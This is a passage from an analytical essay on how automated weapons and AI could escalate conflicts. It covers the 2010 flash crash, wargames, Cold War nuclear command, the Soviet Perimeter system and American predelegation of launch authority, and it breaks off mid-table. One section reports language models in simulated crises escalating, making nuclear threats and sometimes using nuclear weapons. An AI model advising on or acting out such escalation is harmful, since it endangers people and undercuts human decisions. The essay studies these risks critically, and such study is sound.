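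Another piece of software halted the fall. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose, according to the official findings reprinted in Mother Jones (2010). CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' slides from that May also date the rebound from the pause (SEC and CFTC, 2010). The spiral ended because other traders changed their behaviour, while the fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

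The pause did not fix a second shortage of buyers, which developed in individual shares at about 2:45. Some of those shares sold for a penny. An advisory committee later judged that the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, as FOW reported in *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

*The Flash Crash*, a study based on detailed records of E-Mini trades, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the three previous days. This is compatible with the official account, because trading behaviour that is harmless on a normal day can make an abnormal day worse. A firm that had checked only its own trading program would have found nothing wrong.

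### From flash crash to flash war

Scharre uses the crash in his book *Army of None* to warn of a "flash war", in which the automated forces of two countries escalate faster than people can follow. The trading programs were mostly doing what their owners had built them to do, and they had interacted every working day, yet the result still surprised everyone. Rival weapons seldom interact before a war, so their owners would have even less experience of how they behave together.

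But the market had help that a battlefield lacks. An exchange can pause buyers and sellers at once, but no authority can do this to two armies, which Scharre made part of his argument in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, who push prices back up, whereas the loss of a warship gives nobody a similar reason to make peace. Deaths in a war are also permanent, while share prices can recover in an hour. These differences suggest that a flash war would be harder to stop than a flash crash, though they do not show that a flash war is likely to start.

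Sceptics can point out that most weapons take much longer to arrive than electronic orders, which are almost instant. If a machine takes one second to make a decision that would take people ten minutes, how much faster the exchange becomes depends on each weapon's travel time.

| Form of attack | Travel time | Time per reply with people deciding | Time per reply with machines deciding | Speed-up |
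|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.3 times |
| Anti-ship missile fired from 30 km away | 100 seconds | About 12 minutes | 101 seconds | 7 times |
| Cyberattack already in position | 1 second | About 10 minutes | 2 seconds | 300 times |

These figures are rough, but the differences are large. Sixty replies would take two minutes in the cyber example and 30 hours with intercontinental missiles, which is long enough for presidents to talk to each other. On this view, flash wars are a serious concern in cyber operations and between forces at close range, but much less of one between distant nuclear forces.

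However, the table assumes that each side responds only after an attack arrives. Two systems set to launch on warning could launch every missile in their silos before the first warhead landed. The sceptical argument therefore depends on governments' willingness to hold back. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to machines. But it lists machine speed as one way AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war themselves.

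A system's actions matter as much as its speed. In a 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, Junichi Fukuda treats automatic air and missile defences as less of a concern than automatic offensive weapons, though the defences may still shoot down an airliner. In the model, a defence that destroys an incoming missile does no damage that the enemy has to answer, so its multiplier is close to zero. Two ships that only shoot down each other's missiles cannot create a spiral. Cyber operations are a harder case because a program may defend a network by attacking the computers from which an intrusion seems to come.

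An automated conventional battle could also reduce the time available for nuclear decisions. Stephen Herzog, of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, gave Keating an example in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. A battle-management program then looks for a replacement and chooses a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The choice makes military sense, but it might leave China seconds instead of minutes to work out whether the missile was nuclear.

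Machines may also respond badly to restraint. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, imagines weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity. If the enemy eased off to make room for talks, such weapons might respond by attacking harder. They might also misclassify a show of resolve as preparation for an assault. In the model, a smaller action always leads to a smaller reply. Laird's weapons would break that rule, and no amount of caution by the other side would make them attack less. His argument is theoretical, and an engineer could presumably program a weapon to hold fire when the enemy does. But an enemy could then use a false pause to reload, so commanders might not want that feature.

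### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame about a crisis between countries that all have artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. The game is set in a future in which China dominates East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. In an interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

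Fukuda's article describes the game move by move. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack achieved little because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend much on Laoshi. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched the exercise.

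Next, on the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, using drones and AI to keep Japanese merchant ships in port, and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had yet died when Japan and the United States decided that China had gone too far and sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard.

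China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus. Some missiles got through and killed people, the fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

Wong had wondered beforehand whether robots might simply destroy one another without anybody caring. "It was a different game after that," she said of the first human deaths. In the model's terms, the multiplier jumped when the submarine sank. Until then, attacks on machines had seemed of little consequence to China, but they set off the submarine hunt that ended in deaths. Uncrewed forces may therefore weaken each reply while making the first few attacks more tempting.

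RAND's summary reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Fukuda puts more weight on confusion over what the Chinese AI intended and on the low stakes of attacking machines. In his account, the most serious step was the sinking of the submarine, which the Japanese and American side chose deliberately after several provocations. The game is therefore better evidence that automation can make an opponent hard to understand than that two automated systems reacting to each other will quickly escalate to war.

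The players also used the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve. Switching a ship's defences to automatic resembles Schelling's driver throwing away the steering wheel, except that a defensive system threatens only those who attack it. China chose to watch the exercise, perhaps because the signal worked or because it had never intended to attack those ships. In a real crisis, China might not have been able to tell which setting the ships were using.

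RAND concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones. One possible reason is that an attacker who would have to kill soldiers, such as the American brigade in West Berlin, can expect their country to fight back, while one who would only have to destroy drones may hope to face just a protest and a demand for compensation. But RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. An ally may be satisfied with a drone squadron that a determined enemy would readily attack. RAND's summary states both findings tentatively and doesn't explain how they fit together.

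Wong's team at RAND also examined how the two sides had organised their forces. Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and sent machines into danger. China left more decisions to machines but had people aboard its submarine. The team judged China's arrangement more likely to cause escalation, because machines decide too quickly for anyone to intervene and human deaths create pressure to retaliate. However, the more cautious arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting while China chose when to escalate.

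One game cannot establish this. China differed from its opponents in its aims as well as its use of machines, and its desire to impose its will might have led it to escalate even without AI. Researchers would need to swap the two sides' mixtures of humans and machines and play many more games to separate the two causes. Most of the weapons in the game did not exist, so the results also depended on assumptions about how they would behave. RAND called the report exploratory and recommended games with other scenarios.

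A more recent game suggests that people may be reluctant to hand over control. Keating took part in it at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, playing a senior Chinese military official in a crisis over Taiwan. The players had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. It had been 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group switched it on but required a human order before it fired. In the next stage of the scenario, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing several people and bringing the two countries close to war.

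The organisers had written the malfunction into the script, so it is not evidence of how often such systems would fail. The players' choices are more informative. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. But the players were policy specialists and congressional staff in a conference room, and a captain facing incoming missiles might choose differently.

### Incidents outside the game room

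There is no well-documented case of two automated weapon systems starting a war by reacting to each other. In real incidents, machines contributed to a clash, but people made the main decisions.

In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the automated Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Many Iranians believed the Americans had done it on purpose. Yet Iran did not answer with a larger attack, perhaps because it was exhausted and its leaders had days to think. It accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq later that month.

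The American response when Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone in June 2019 fits part of RAND's argument. Donald Trump approved a retaliatory strike but then called it off, saying that it might have killed 150 people and would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Iran may also have been more willing to fire because nobody was on board, although this is harder to establish. The drone was not making decisions about force, so the case is evidence about the effects of removing crews more than about automation.

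India and Pakistan both used weapons with AI features during their brief conflict in 2025. Keating reports that false information, some of it AI-generated, flooded social media in both countries, hid what was happening on the battlefield and pushed each side towards a more aggressive stance. This comes closer to the feedback model, since each public was reacting to an exaggerated picture of what the other side had done. But the exaggeration came from videos and posts, and there is no public evidence that either side's weapons reacted automatically to the other's.

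Existing rules give crews little guidance about uncrewed craft. In a study described by Breaking Defense, Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security, found that some agreements between the United States and China cover only crewed ships and aircraft. Others require precautions, such as a permanent lookout, that an uncrewed vessel cannot take. A captain who meets a drone behaving strangely may have no agreed way to tell a fault from a provocation.

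### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. In the best-known early study, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had models run eight imaginary countries and choose from a fixed list of diplomatic and military actions. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in a few cases models used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues (2024), compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models made many of the same broad choices as the experts but differed on particular actions.

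*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes another game, with a different result. A team led by AI handled a Taiwan crisis more cautiously than a human team did, but China invaded when it faced the AI team and backed down when it faced the human team. The institute attributed the difference to the human team's early firmness. With so few plays the difference could be chance, but a less aggressive player does not always get a more peaceful outcome.

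Evidence from the newer AI models of 2026 remains inconclusive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, placed several of them in simulated nuclear crises. The models chose actions on a scale that reached tactical nuclear use at 450 and ended at 1,000, a full strategic nuclear exchange. Every model made nuclear threats, but they used tactical weapons less readily than they threatened to and seldom reached strategic war. Two of those wars resulted partly from a rule that added random escalation, which raised GPT-5.2's choices of 950 and 725 to 1,000. The models sometimes reduced their aggression, but never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing.

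League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cite a figure of 95% for the share of Payne's simulations that included tactical nuclear use. A simulation would count if either player used such a weapon. At 95%, tactical use is still "less common" than threats, which were universal.

League and Dawson's article, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, reports a small experiment that produced much less violence. They put two nuclear-armed countries into a border crisis and let the models set their own aims. The models avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when that side was instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that earlier results came from the goals written into the games. Payne looks for the cause in the models, while Ankit Panda and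 Andrew Reddie blame training texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. League and Dawson admit that they cannot tell which explanation is right, because they ran each version only a few times and their game, unlike Payne's, allowed free-form moves. They propose a few hundred runs with one model, changing one feature at a time.

Running the same model many times would measure precisely how it tends to act, but not whether those actions make sense. In League and Dawson's simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation. Something similar could happen in a nuclear crisis game. The training texts contain plenty of theory and fiction about nuclear war, but no record of a real one between two states.

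Even a reliable finding about these models would be weak evidence about a fielded response system. In the games, a model reads a description of a crisis, such as a border dispute, and picks from a list of actions that runs from a protest to a nuclear strike, whereas a warship's defences classify radar tracks and fire under narrow conditions. The games also proceed in turns with no time limit, so they cannot test what happens when two systems react within seconds. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly doubts that abstract games between models reveal much about real escalation.

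The games are more relevant to models that advise officials. Rivera and colleagues warned that officials who came to rely on a model's recommendations might in practice let it make the decisions. Keating mentions that the top American general in South Korea has told reporters he regularly consults ChatGPT about command decisions. If advisers on both sides used models with the same bias towards escalation, a and b might both be above 1 even if a person approved every step.

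To learn how two fielded systems would interact, engineers would have to connect the software of both to a simulator and let each respond to the other. A military can do this with its own systems and those of close allies, but it would have to guess at the rules in a rival's system. A small error in that guess could turn a product of 0.9 into one of 1.2.

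## Centralised command

Someone has to be able to stop automated forces when they start reacting to each other, and centralised command gives one authority that power. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a spectrum, from forces in which one person or a few people hold all decision rights to forces that share those rights equally. Most forces fall in between, and nuclear forces are usually near the centralised end.

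### From sensor report to recall

The American system for launching land-based nuclear missiles is highly centralised, and its main steps are public. Satellites and radars send data to a warning centre, where officers judge whether an attack is under way. If they think it may be, they bring the president into a conference call and set out the options. The president alone decides, and proves his identity with a code from a card he carries. The Pentagon's command centre then puts the decision into a short coded message. A person has to start this last stage, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the system then delivers the order to distant commanders automatically.

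Underground launch crews compare the message with codes from a locked safe. If the codes match, the two officers in each crew turn their keys together. Five crews watch over each squadron of 50 missiles. Any two crews can launch all the missiles, even if the other three refuse, but one crew can't launch them alone.

Matching codes prove that an order came from the right place, but not that there was a good reason for it. If a president had ordered a launch because of the 1979 training tape, the codes would have been valid. Likewise, when a central program makes the decision, authentication keeps out forged orders but gives the program's mistaken orders full authority.

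The last step is recall, which is possible for a bomber but not for a missile in flight. During the Cold War, American bombers sent towards the Soviet Union would turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. Under this rule a broken radio would have stopped the attack, but it could have started a war if crews had been told to continue until recalled. The designers of an automated response system also have to decide what a unit should do when it receives no message.

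### What one authority can do

A central headquarters can compare reports that no single unit sees together. For example, a captain who loses contact with a drone may suspect an attack, but if headquarters has lost contact with drones in five oceans on the same morning, it may suspect a fault in its latest software update. Headquarters may also know things that no sensor measures, such as a rival's announced exercise or the progress of peace talks.

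Centralised command can also hold every unit to the same policy. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without orders from Moscow, killing its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. American leaders had earlier agreed to bomb the responsible missile site if a U-2 was shot down, but President John F. Kennedy held back. Moscow told its officers in Cuba that they had acted too hastily, and the next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove his missiles from the island.

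Each leader could bargain because he could expect his forces to obey him. If the nearest American squadron had held standing permission to retaliate, Kennedy's restraint might have come too late. In the feedback model, the central authorities reduced the next reply to zero after a local unit had escalated. One crisis cannot show that leaders are generally calmer than local officers, and a reckless leader could use the same control to order a larger attack.

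A central computer could also combine reports and apply one policy everywhere. But it could bargain only if a person could change its instructions during the crisis, or if its designers had allowed it to make concessions by itself. No authority can pause two armies the way an exchange paused trading during the flash crash, but two governments with central control could agree by telephone to pause their own forces.

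### The always/never dilemma

A government wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever its leaders order their use, and never to go off otherwise. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (nuclear command, control and communications) credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the always/never problem. The two aims conflict because every lock or confirmation that prevents an unwanted launch can also prevent a wanted one.

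Suppose a headquarters has five routes for sending orders to its missiles, and the routes fail independently. Each has a 50% chance of surviving an attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of producing a false launch order. These numbers are invented. The table shows what happens as crews require the same order from more routes.

| Crews launch if the order arrives by | Chance that a real order gets through after an attack | Chance of a false launch each year |
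|---|---|---|
| Any one route | 97% | About 1 in 200 |
| At least two routes | 81% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| At least three routes | 50% | About 1 in 100 million |

The last column counts false orders as agreeing if they arrive in the same year, so it overstates the danger from independent faults. Requiring two routes to agree makes false launches from such faults about 500 times rarer and lowers reliability by only 16 percentage points. It doesn't protect against a fault at the headquarters, where all five routes begin. If the software there mistakenly orders a launch, the same false order will travel down every route, and the crews will receive matching orders.

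Feaver distinguished assertive control, which gives priority to never using the weapons without authorisation, from delegative control, which gives priority to always being able to use them when ordered. Under assertive control, leaders decide whether the weapons can be used, for example by fitting locks that open only with a code they issue, but the system may be unable to retaliate once they are dead. Under delegative control, subordinates hold usable weapons and leaders rely on their training and discipline, so a frightened officer may be able to start a nuclear war.

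These categories can change during a crisis. The Nautilus Institute paper suggests that some states cannot risk their weapons failing in the worst case, so they may tighten or loosen control as events unfold. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that loosening it early is dangerous. Steps that keep weapons ready, such as moving warheads out of storage or handing out codes, can also remove barriers to unwanted use. A conflict might then turn nuclear even though neither government had crossed the other's declared red line.

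*Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) examines these choices in South Asia. India promises to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, so it can keep tight control of them for longer. Pakistan has developed short-range nuclear missiles to stop an Indian invasion, but Indian tanks could overrun them before the order to fire arrived. This gives Pakistan a reason to let field commanders use them earlier.

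Automated retaliation does not fit neatly on either side of Feaver's contrast. It gives no officer any discretion, so a ruler may regard the machine as an extension of his own authority. But it is also a kind of delegation, because the machine can retaliate after the ruler has died and can no longer change his mind.

### How central control fails

The obvious danger of centralised command is decapitation, because a central headquarters gives the enemy one very valuable target. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes an American general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", and reports that precision strikes there had killed one Russian general after another. The US Air Force runs air campaigns from large operations centres, usually at fixed sites near the fighting, which RAND researchers describe as a significant vulnerability. These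 examples come from conventional war, and nuclear powers protect their leaders much better. From 1961 to 1990, the United States always had a general aboard an airborne plane that could take over command of its nuclear forces.

Killing the enemy's leaders can also harm the attacker. A dead president cannot order a ceasefire, and surviving commanders may not trust anyone who claims to have replaced him. If an automated system is already retaliating, destroying the only place from which it can be stopped leaves the attacker worse off. An attacker therefore has some reason to spare the capital in a limited war, unless it expects to destroy most of the enemy's weapons as well.

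Leaders may also survive but lose contact with their forces. A missile crew that hears nothing from the capital cannot easily tell whether the capital has been destroyed or a cable has been cut. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised command nodes make a network more efficient but can also create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. An enemy who thinks that disabling one node will stop the whole arsenal from firing has more reason to attack. The enemy also has reason to hide such a weakness, since revealing it would give the defender a chance to repair it. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns of such incentives to misrepresent the balance of power. This secrecy adds to the danger, because the defender may enter a crisis believing that its nuclear threat is sound while its rival believes the opposite.

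Overload can disable a headquarters without any attack. In the false alarms of 1980, officers had only minutes to reconcile displays that contradicted one another. A large conventional battle would produce far more reports, and commanders would be strongly tempted to act on all of them. According to Air University's *Mission Command*, senior leaders who can watch a battle in real time tend to intervene when a junior commander does something unexpected. Junior commanders then lose the habit of deciding for themselves, so they are out of practice if the links to headquarters later fail and they have to make the decisions.

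Computers can process information much faster than a human staff, but an enemy can also give them more to process. The RAND Corporation studied this problem in a 2026 report, summarised in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Combining data from many sensors into one accurate picture is what computer scientists call an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer quickly in every case. The report describes hypothetical software that would direct decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements to make the enemy's problem as hard as possible. A central picture can still be useful, because approximate answers are often good enough, but a larger computer can't guarantee that it is correct.

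Finally, a central mistake can affect every unit at once. The faulty chip of June 1980 led bomber crews at many bases to start their engines. In July 2024 about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed because they had all received the same faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. A military that ran its whole force from one learned model would have a similar weakness. Having people at each base check the model's orders would help only if they had another source of information.

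### Perimeter

Soviet leaders in the late Cold War feared that American missiles might destroy Moscow before anyone there could order retaliation. Launch on warning was one option, but it carried the danger of a false alarm. The Soviets also built Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985 and was meant to pass on an order to retaliate even if the leaders had died.

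One of the fullest public descriptions of Perimeter is Nicholas Thompson's 2009 Wired article, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. Thompson interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on the system. According to the article, Perimeter was partly dormant in peacetime, and a senior official had to activate it during a crisis. It then used sensors for ground shocks, radiation and air pressure to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

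If the sensors indicated an explosion, Perimeter checked whether it still had a connection to the General Staff, the headquarters of the Soviet armed forces. If the connection was working and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down on the assumption that someone in authority was still alive. If the connection was dead, it gave launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, who needed no further permission from their superiors.

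The officers could then launch command rockets from heavily protected silos. These rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew over the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, so the attacker could not prevent retaliation just by cutting cables and destroying radio masts. The United States had similar rockets until 1991, but a person in the normal chain of command had to order their launch.

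Accounts differ on how much Perimeter did by itself. Horowitz writes that in most accounts, it would contact the General Staff and, if it received no response, transfer authority to local commanders and fire the rockets that transmitted their launch orders. It is unclear in that version whether anyone had to approve firing the rockets. In Thompson's version, the bunker officers had to decide and could refuse. David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but chose one that kept people in the bunker. Horowitz also notes disagreement about whether Perimeter was ever fully deployed. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with former Soviet insiders, who may have known only part of a secret programme.

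American bomber crews turned back if they heard nothing, whereas Perimeter was designed to prepare for launch if communications went silent after a nuclear explosion. Requiring activation, an explosion and a lost connection made a peacetime accident very unlikely. But in a war, these conditions were more likely to occur together. Leaders would activate the system because they feared an attack, and conventional bombing might already have cut the lines to the General Staff. A single nuclear explosion, even an accidental one, could then meet the last condition. The officers in the bunker would have little information to distinguish this from a full-scale attack.

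Yarynich nevertheless thought that Perimeter made the world safer, because Soviet leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths could wait instead of launching on an uncertain warning. This also helps explain why Moscow kept the system secret, since it could reassure Soviet leaders even if their enemies did not know about it. His argument is plausible, but he had helped to build Perimeter, and there is no public record of a Soviet leader choosing to wait because of it.

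Perimeter's present state is uncertain. In December 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said it still existed and was on combat duty. No outsider has publicly confirmed which sensors it now uses, whether officers still make the final decision, or when it is active. Russian politicians still use it as a threat. During a quarrel with Donald Trump in the summer of 2025, the former president Dmitry Medvedev reminded him of the Dead Hand. Trump responded by announcing he had moved two nuclear submarines.

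### A wargame about losing control of the arsenal

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to test whether leaders would strike early if they feared that a cyberattack could cut them off from their nuclear weapons. The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally powerful neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed to rule it. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

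The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system had a weakness that would let the enemy stop them launching. Some received a cyber weapon, or "exploit", that could do the same to the enemy. Others had both or neither. The instructions described the weakness and the exploit in almost the same words, as having a high chance of success and an effect of uncertain duration. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, and players answered surveys about their reasons.

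| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis | Used the exploit in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% | Not given one |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | Not given one |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only 9% did in the second. Fear of losing control did not produce the early strikes that many theorists expect. Among players whose team had only a weakness, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the weakness encouraged nuclear restraint. Some wanted to avoid a nuclear confrontation because they doubted their weapons would work.

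Players' confidence in their own cyber weapons was more dangerous. In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on nuclear command. More than 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Schneider and colleagues conclude that players trusted their own cyber weapons too much, even though the instructions were equally cautious about both sides. A fragile central system may therefore be more likely to tempt an enemy to attack than to make its owner panic.

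Teams also found risky ways to protect themselves. One gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate for a nuclear attack or for a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the enemy so. Under that plan, a cyberattack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war. Other teams proposed "dead hand" orders or automatic launch. They had rediscovered the reasoning behind Perimeter, in some cases without its requirement for evidence of a nuclear explosion. These ideas come from the teams' written plans, so they are better evidence of how players reasoned than of how often real leaders would do the same.

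The differences in nuclear use are also based on few cases. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21% was roughly six teams and 11% roughly three. Only 16% of players claimed nuclear expertise. No opponent reacted to the players' plans, so a team could order an attack without facing a response. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon unusually powerful, and say such a weapon would probably work only against a highly centralised system with few backups. They recommend fewer central hubs and more connections between them. A president could then keep sole authority over launch without depending on a single building or cable.

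### Does AI favour central control?

Headquarters have traditionally delegated decisions partly because no staff could follow everything at once. AI might remove that limit by reading every report and sending instructions to every unit. Breaking Defense describes the temptation to run a whole war from an "all-seeing HQ", but the experts it consulted preferred using AI to support local initiative.

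The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) also favours a middle course. It recommends mission command, in which senior leaders set the aim and local commanders choose how to achieve it. According to ScienceBlog, the report argues that the main constraint is information, which better thinking can't replace. A platoon can see that a bridge has collapsed, while headquarters knows that reinforcements are coming by another road. AI can help both make better decisions, but each still lacks information the other has.

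The argument for local control is strongest where the enemy can jam radios. If every drone could send clear video to headquarters without interruption, much of the local advantage would disappear. The argument is also weaker for nuclear retaliation, because most evidence of a missile attack reaches the warning centre first. A submarine captain deep underwater knows less than headquarters about whether a war has begun, and might have better information only after headquarters has gone silent.

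AI could also make headquarters smaller. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that Chinese cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes would endanger the large staffs that American commanders rely on. It recommends smaller staffs supported by AI, with people who can check the AI's advice and take over if networks fail. A smaller headquarters would be easier to move and hide, but it would still be a single point of failure if nobody else could make its decisions.

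Politics may matter more than efficiency. Horowitz suggests that autocrats may prefer machines because they fear their own armed forces. An officer with a fighter squadron, for example, could use it to attack the ruler. To reduce this risk, autocrats may promote officers for loyalty instead of skill, or maintain rival forces that can keep one another in check. Robotic forces offer another solution, because a few loyalists at a central command post could control weapons that once needed thousands of soldiers. Automating nuclear launches would also remove the need for officers who might secretly oppose the regime and refuse orders to fire.

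The same distrust could lead an autocrat to reject automation, and Horowitz accepts that a ruler who wants personal control may at first be unwilling to delegate to a machine. Putting every weapon under one command post also removes the protection that rival forces provide, because a plotter who captures that post gains the whole arsenal. During the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters isolated Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and cut his communications, leaving it unclear for three days who controlled the country's nuclear weapons. An automated system that accepted commands from anyone with the right codes would have offered no protection against the plotters.

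There is little evidence yet on which motive is stronger. China's 2024 agreement with the United States on human control of nuclear weapons does not rule out a highly centralised system, because having one person in control at the top would satisfy it. The agreement does not specify how many officers, each with a chance to question the order, should stand between that person and the missiles.

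## Dispersed autonomous forces

Governments can also give many separate units the authority to respond without waiting for an order. They did this with people long before engineers could attempt it with machines, and the best-documented case is American.

### Nuclear authority for commanders

In late 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), broader instructions followed in late 1959. These instructions went to the commanders of American forces in the Atlantic and in Europe, and to the head of the Strategic Air Command. Burr (2001), an analyst at the archive, reports that Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them. Each had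 to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

A commander's options depended on the kind of attack. The table is based on the National Security Archive's description of a summary that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote for President Lyndon Johnson in 1964.

| Attack | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or missile submarines threatening the United States | No | Nuclear weapons against them, high in the air or at sea |
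| Attack on American forces overseas | Yes, as far as the survival of his command allowed | Nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory |
| Strategic attack on the United States | Yes, on the same terms | An attack on Soviet territory, ordered by the head of the Strategic Air Command |

For forces overseas, the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. Burr notes that if Soviet-bloc armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

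The permission lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instructions to the head of the Strategic Air Command. The Atlantic commander's version, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, told him to prepare every possible means of communication beforehand. If he established that none of them worked, he could assume that an enemy had attacked the United States. This resembles the logic of Perimeter, with a general treating silence as evidence of an attack.

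The people who ran this system worried about it. Eisenhower did not want his commanders to pass the authority further down, for example to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe. In January 1961 Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing a large Soviet military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, so they applied throughout the Berlin and Cuban crises. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet he recommended an updated version of the instructions to President Johnson the following year.

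*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes orders, code-named "Furtherance", for what to do if the president died or disappeared during an attack. They called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow called this "dangerous", and Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing it. Johnson agreed in October 1968. Commanders could then order a limited response against the country that had attacked, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

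No commander ever used this authority, but because no attack ever cut off a president, nobody knows how well the safeguards would have worked. The instructions mainly served to make retaliation possible. They probably added little to deterrence because they were secret, although Soviet planners may have guessed that something of the kind existed. Johnson publicly denied in 1964 that any such authority existed, and historians began to write about it only in the early 1980s.

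### Coordinating a swarm

The Joint Chiefs limited their instructions with the phrase "grave necessity", which a general can interpret, but a machine needs conditions that its sensors can check. A large group of machines also needs a way to coordinate. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four ways, which the table applies to 50 drones that have to divide up a set of targets.

| Form of coordination | How the drones divide the targets | Communication needed | Can an enemy stop the group by destroying one part? |
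|---|---|---|---|
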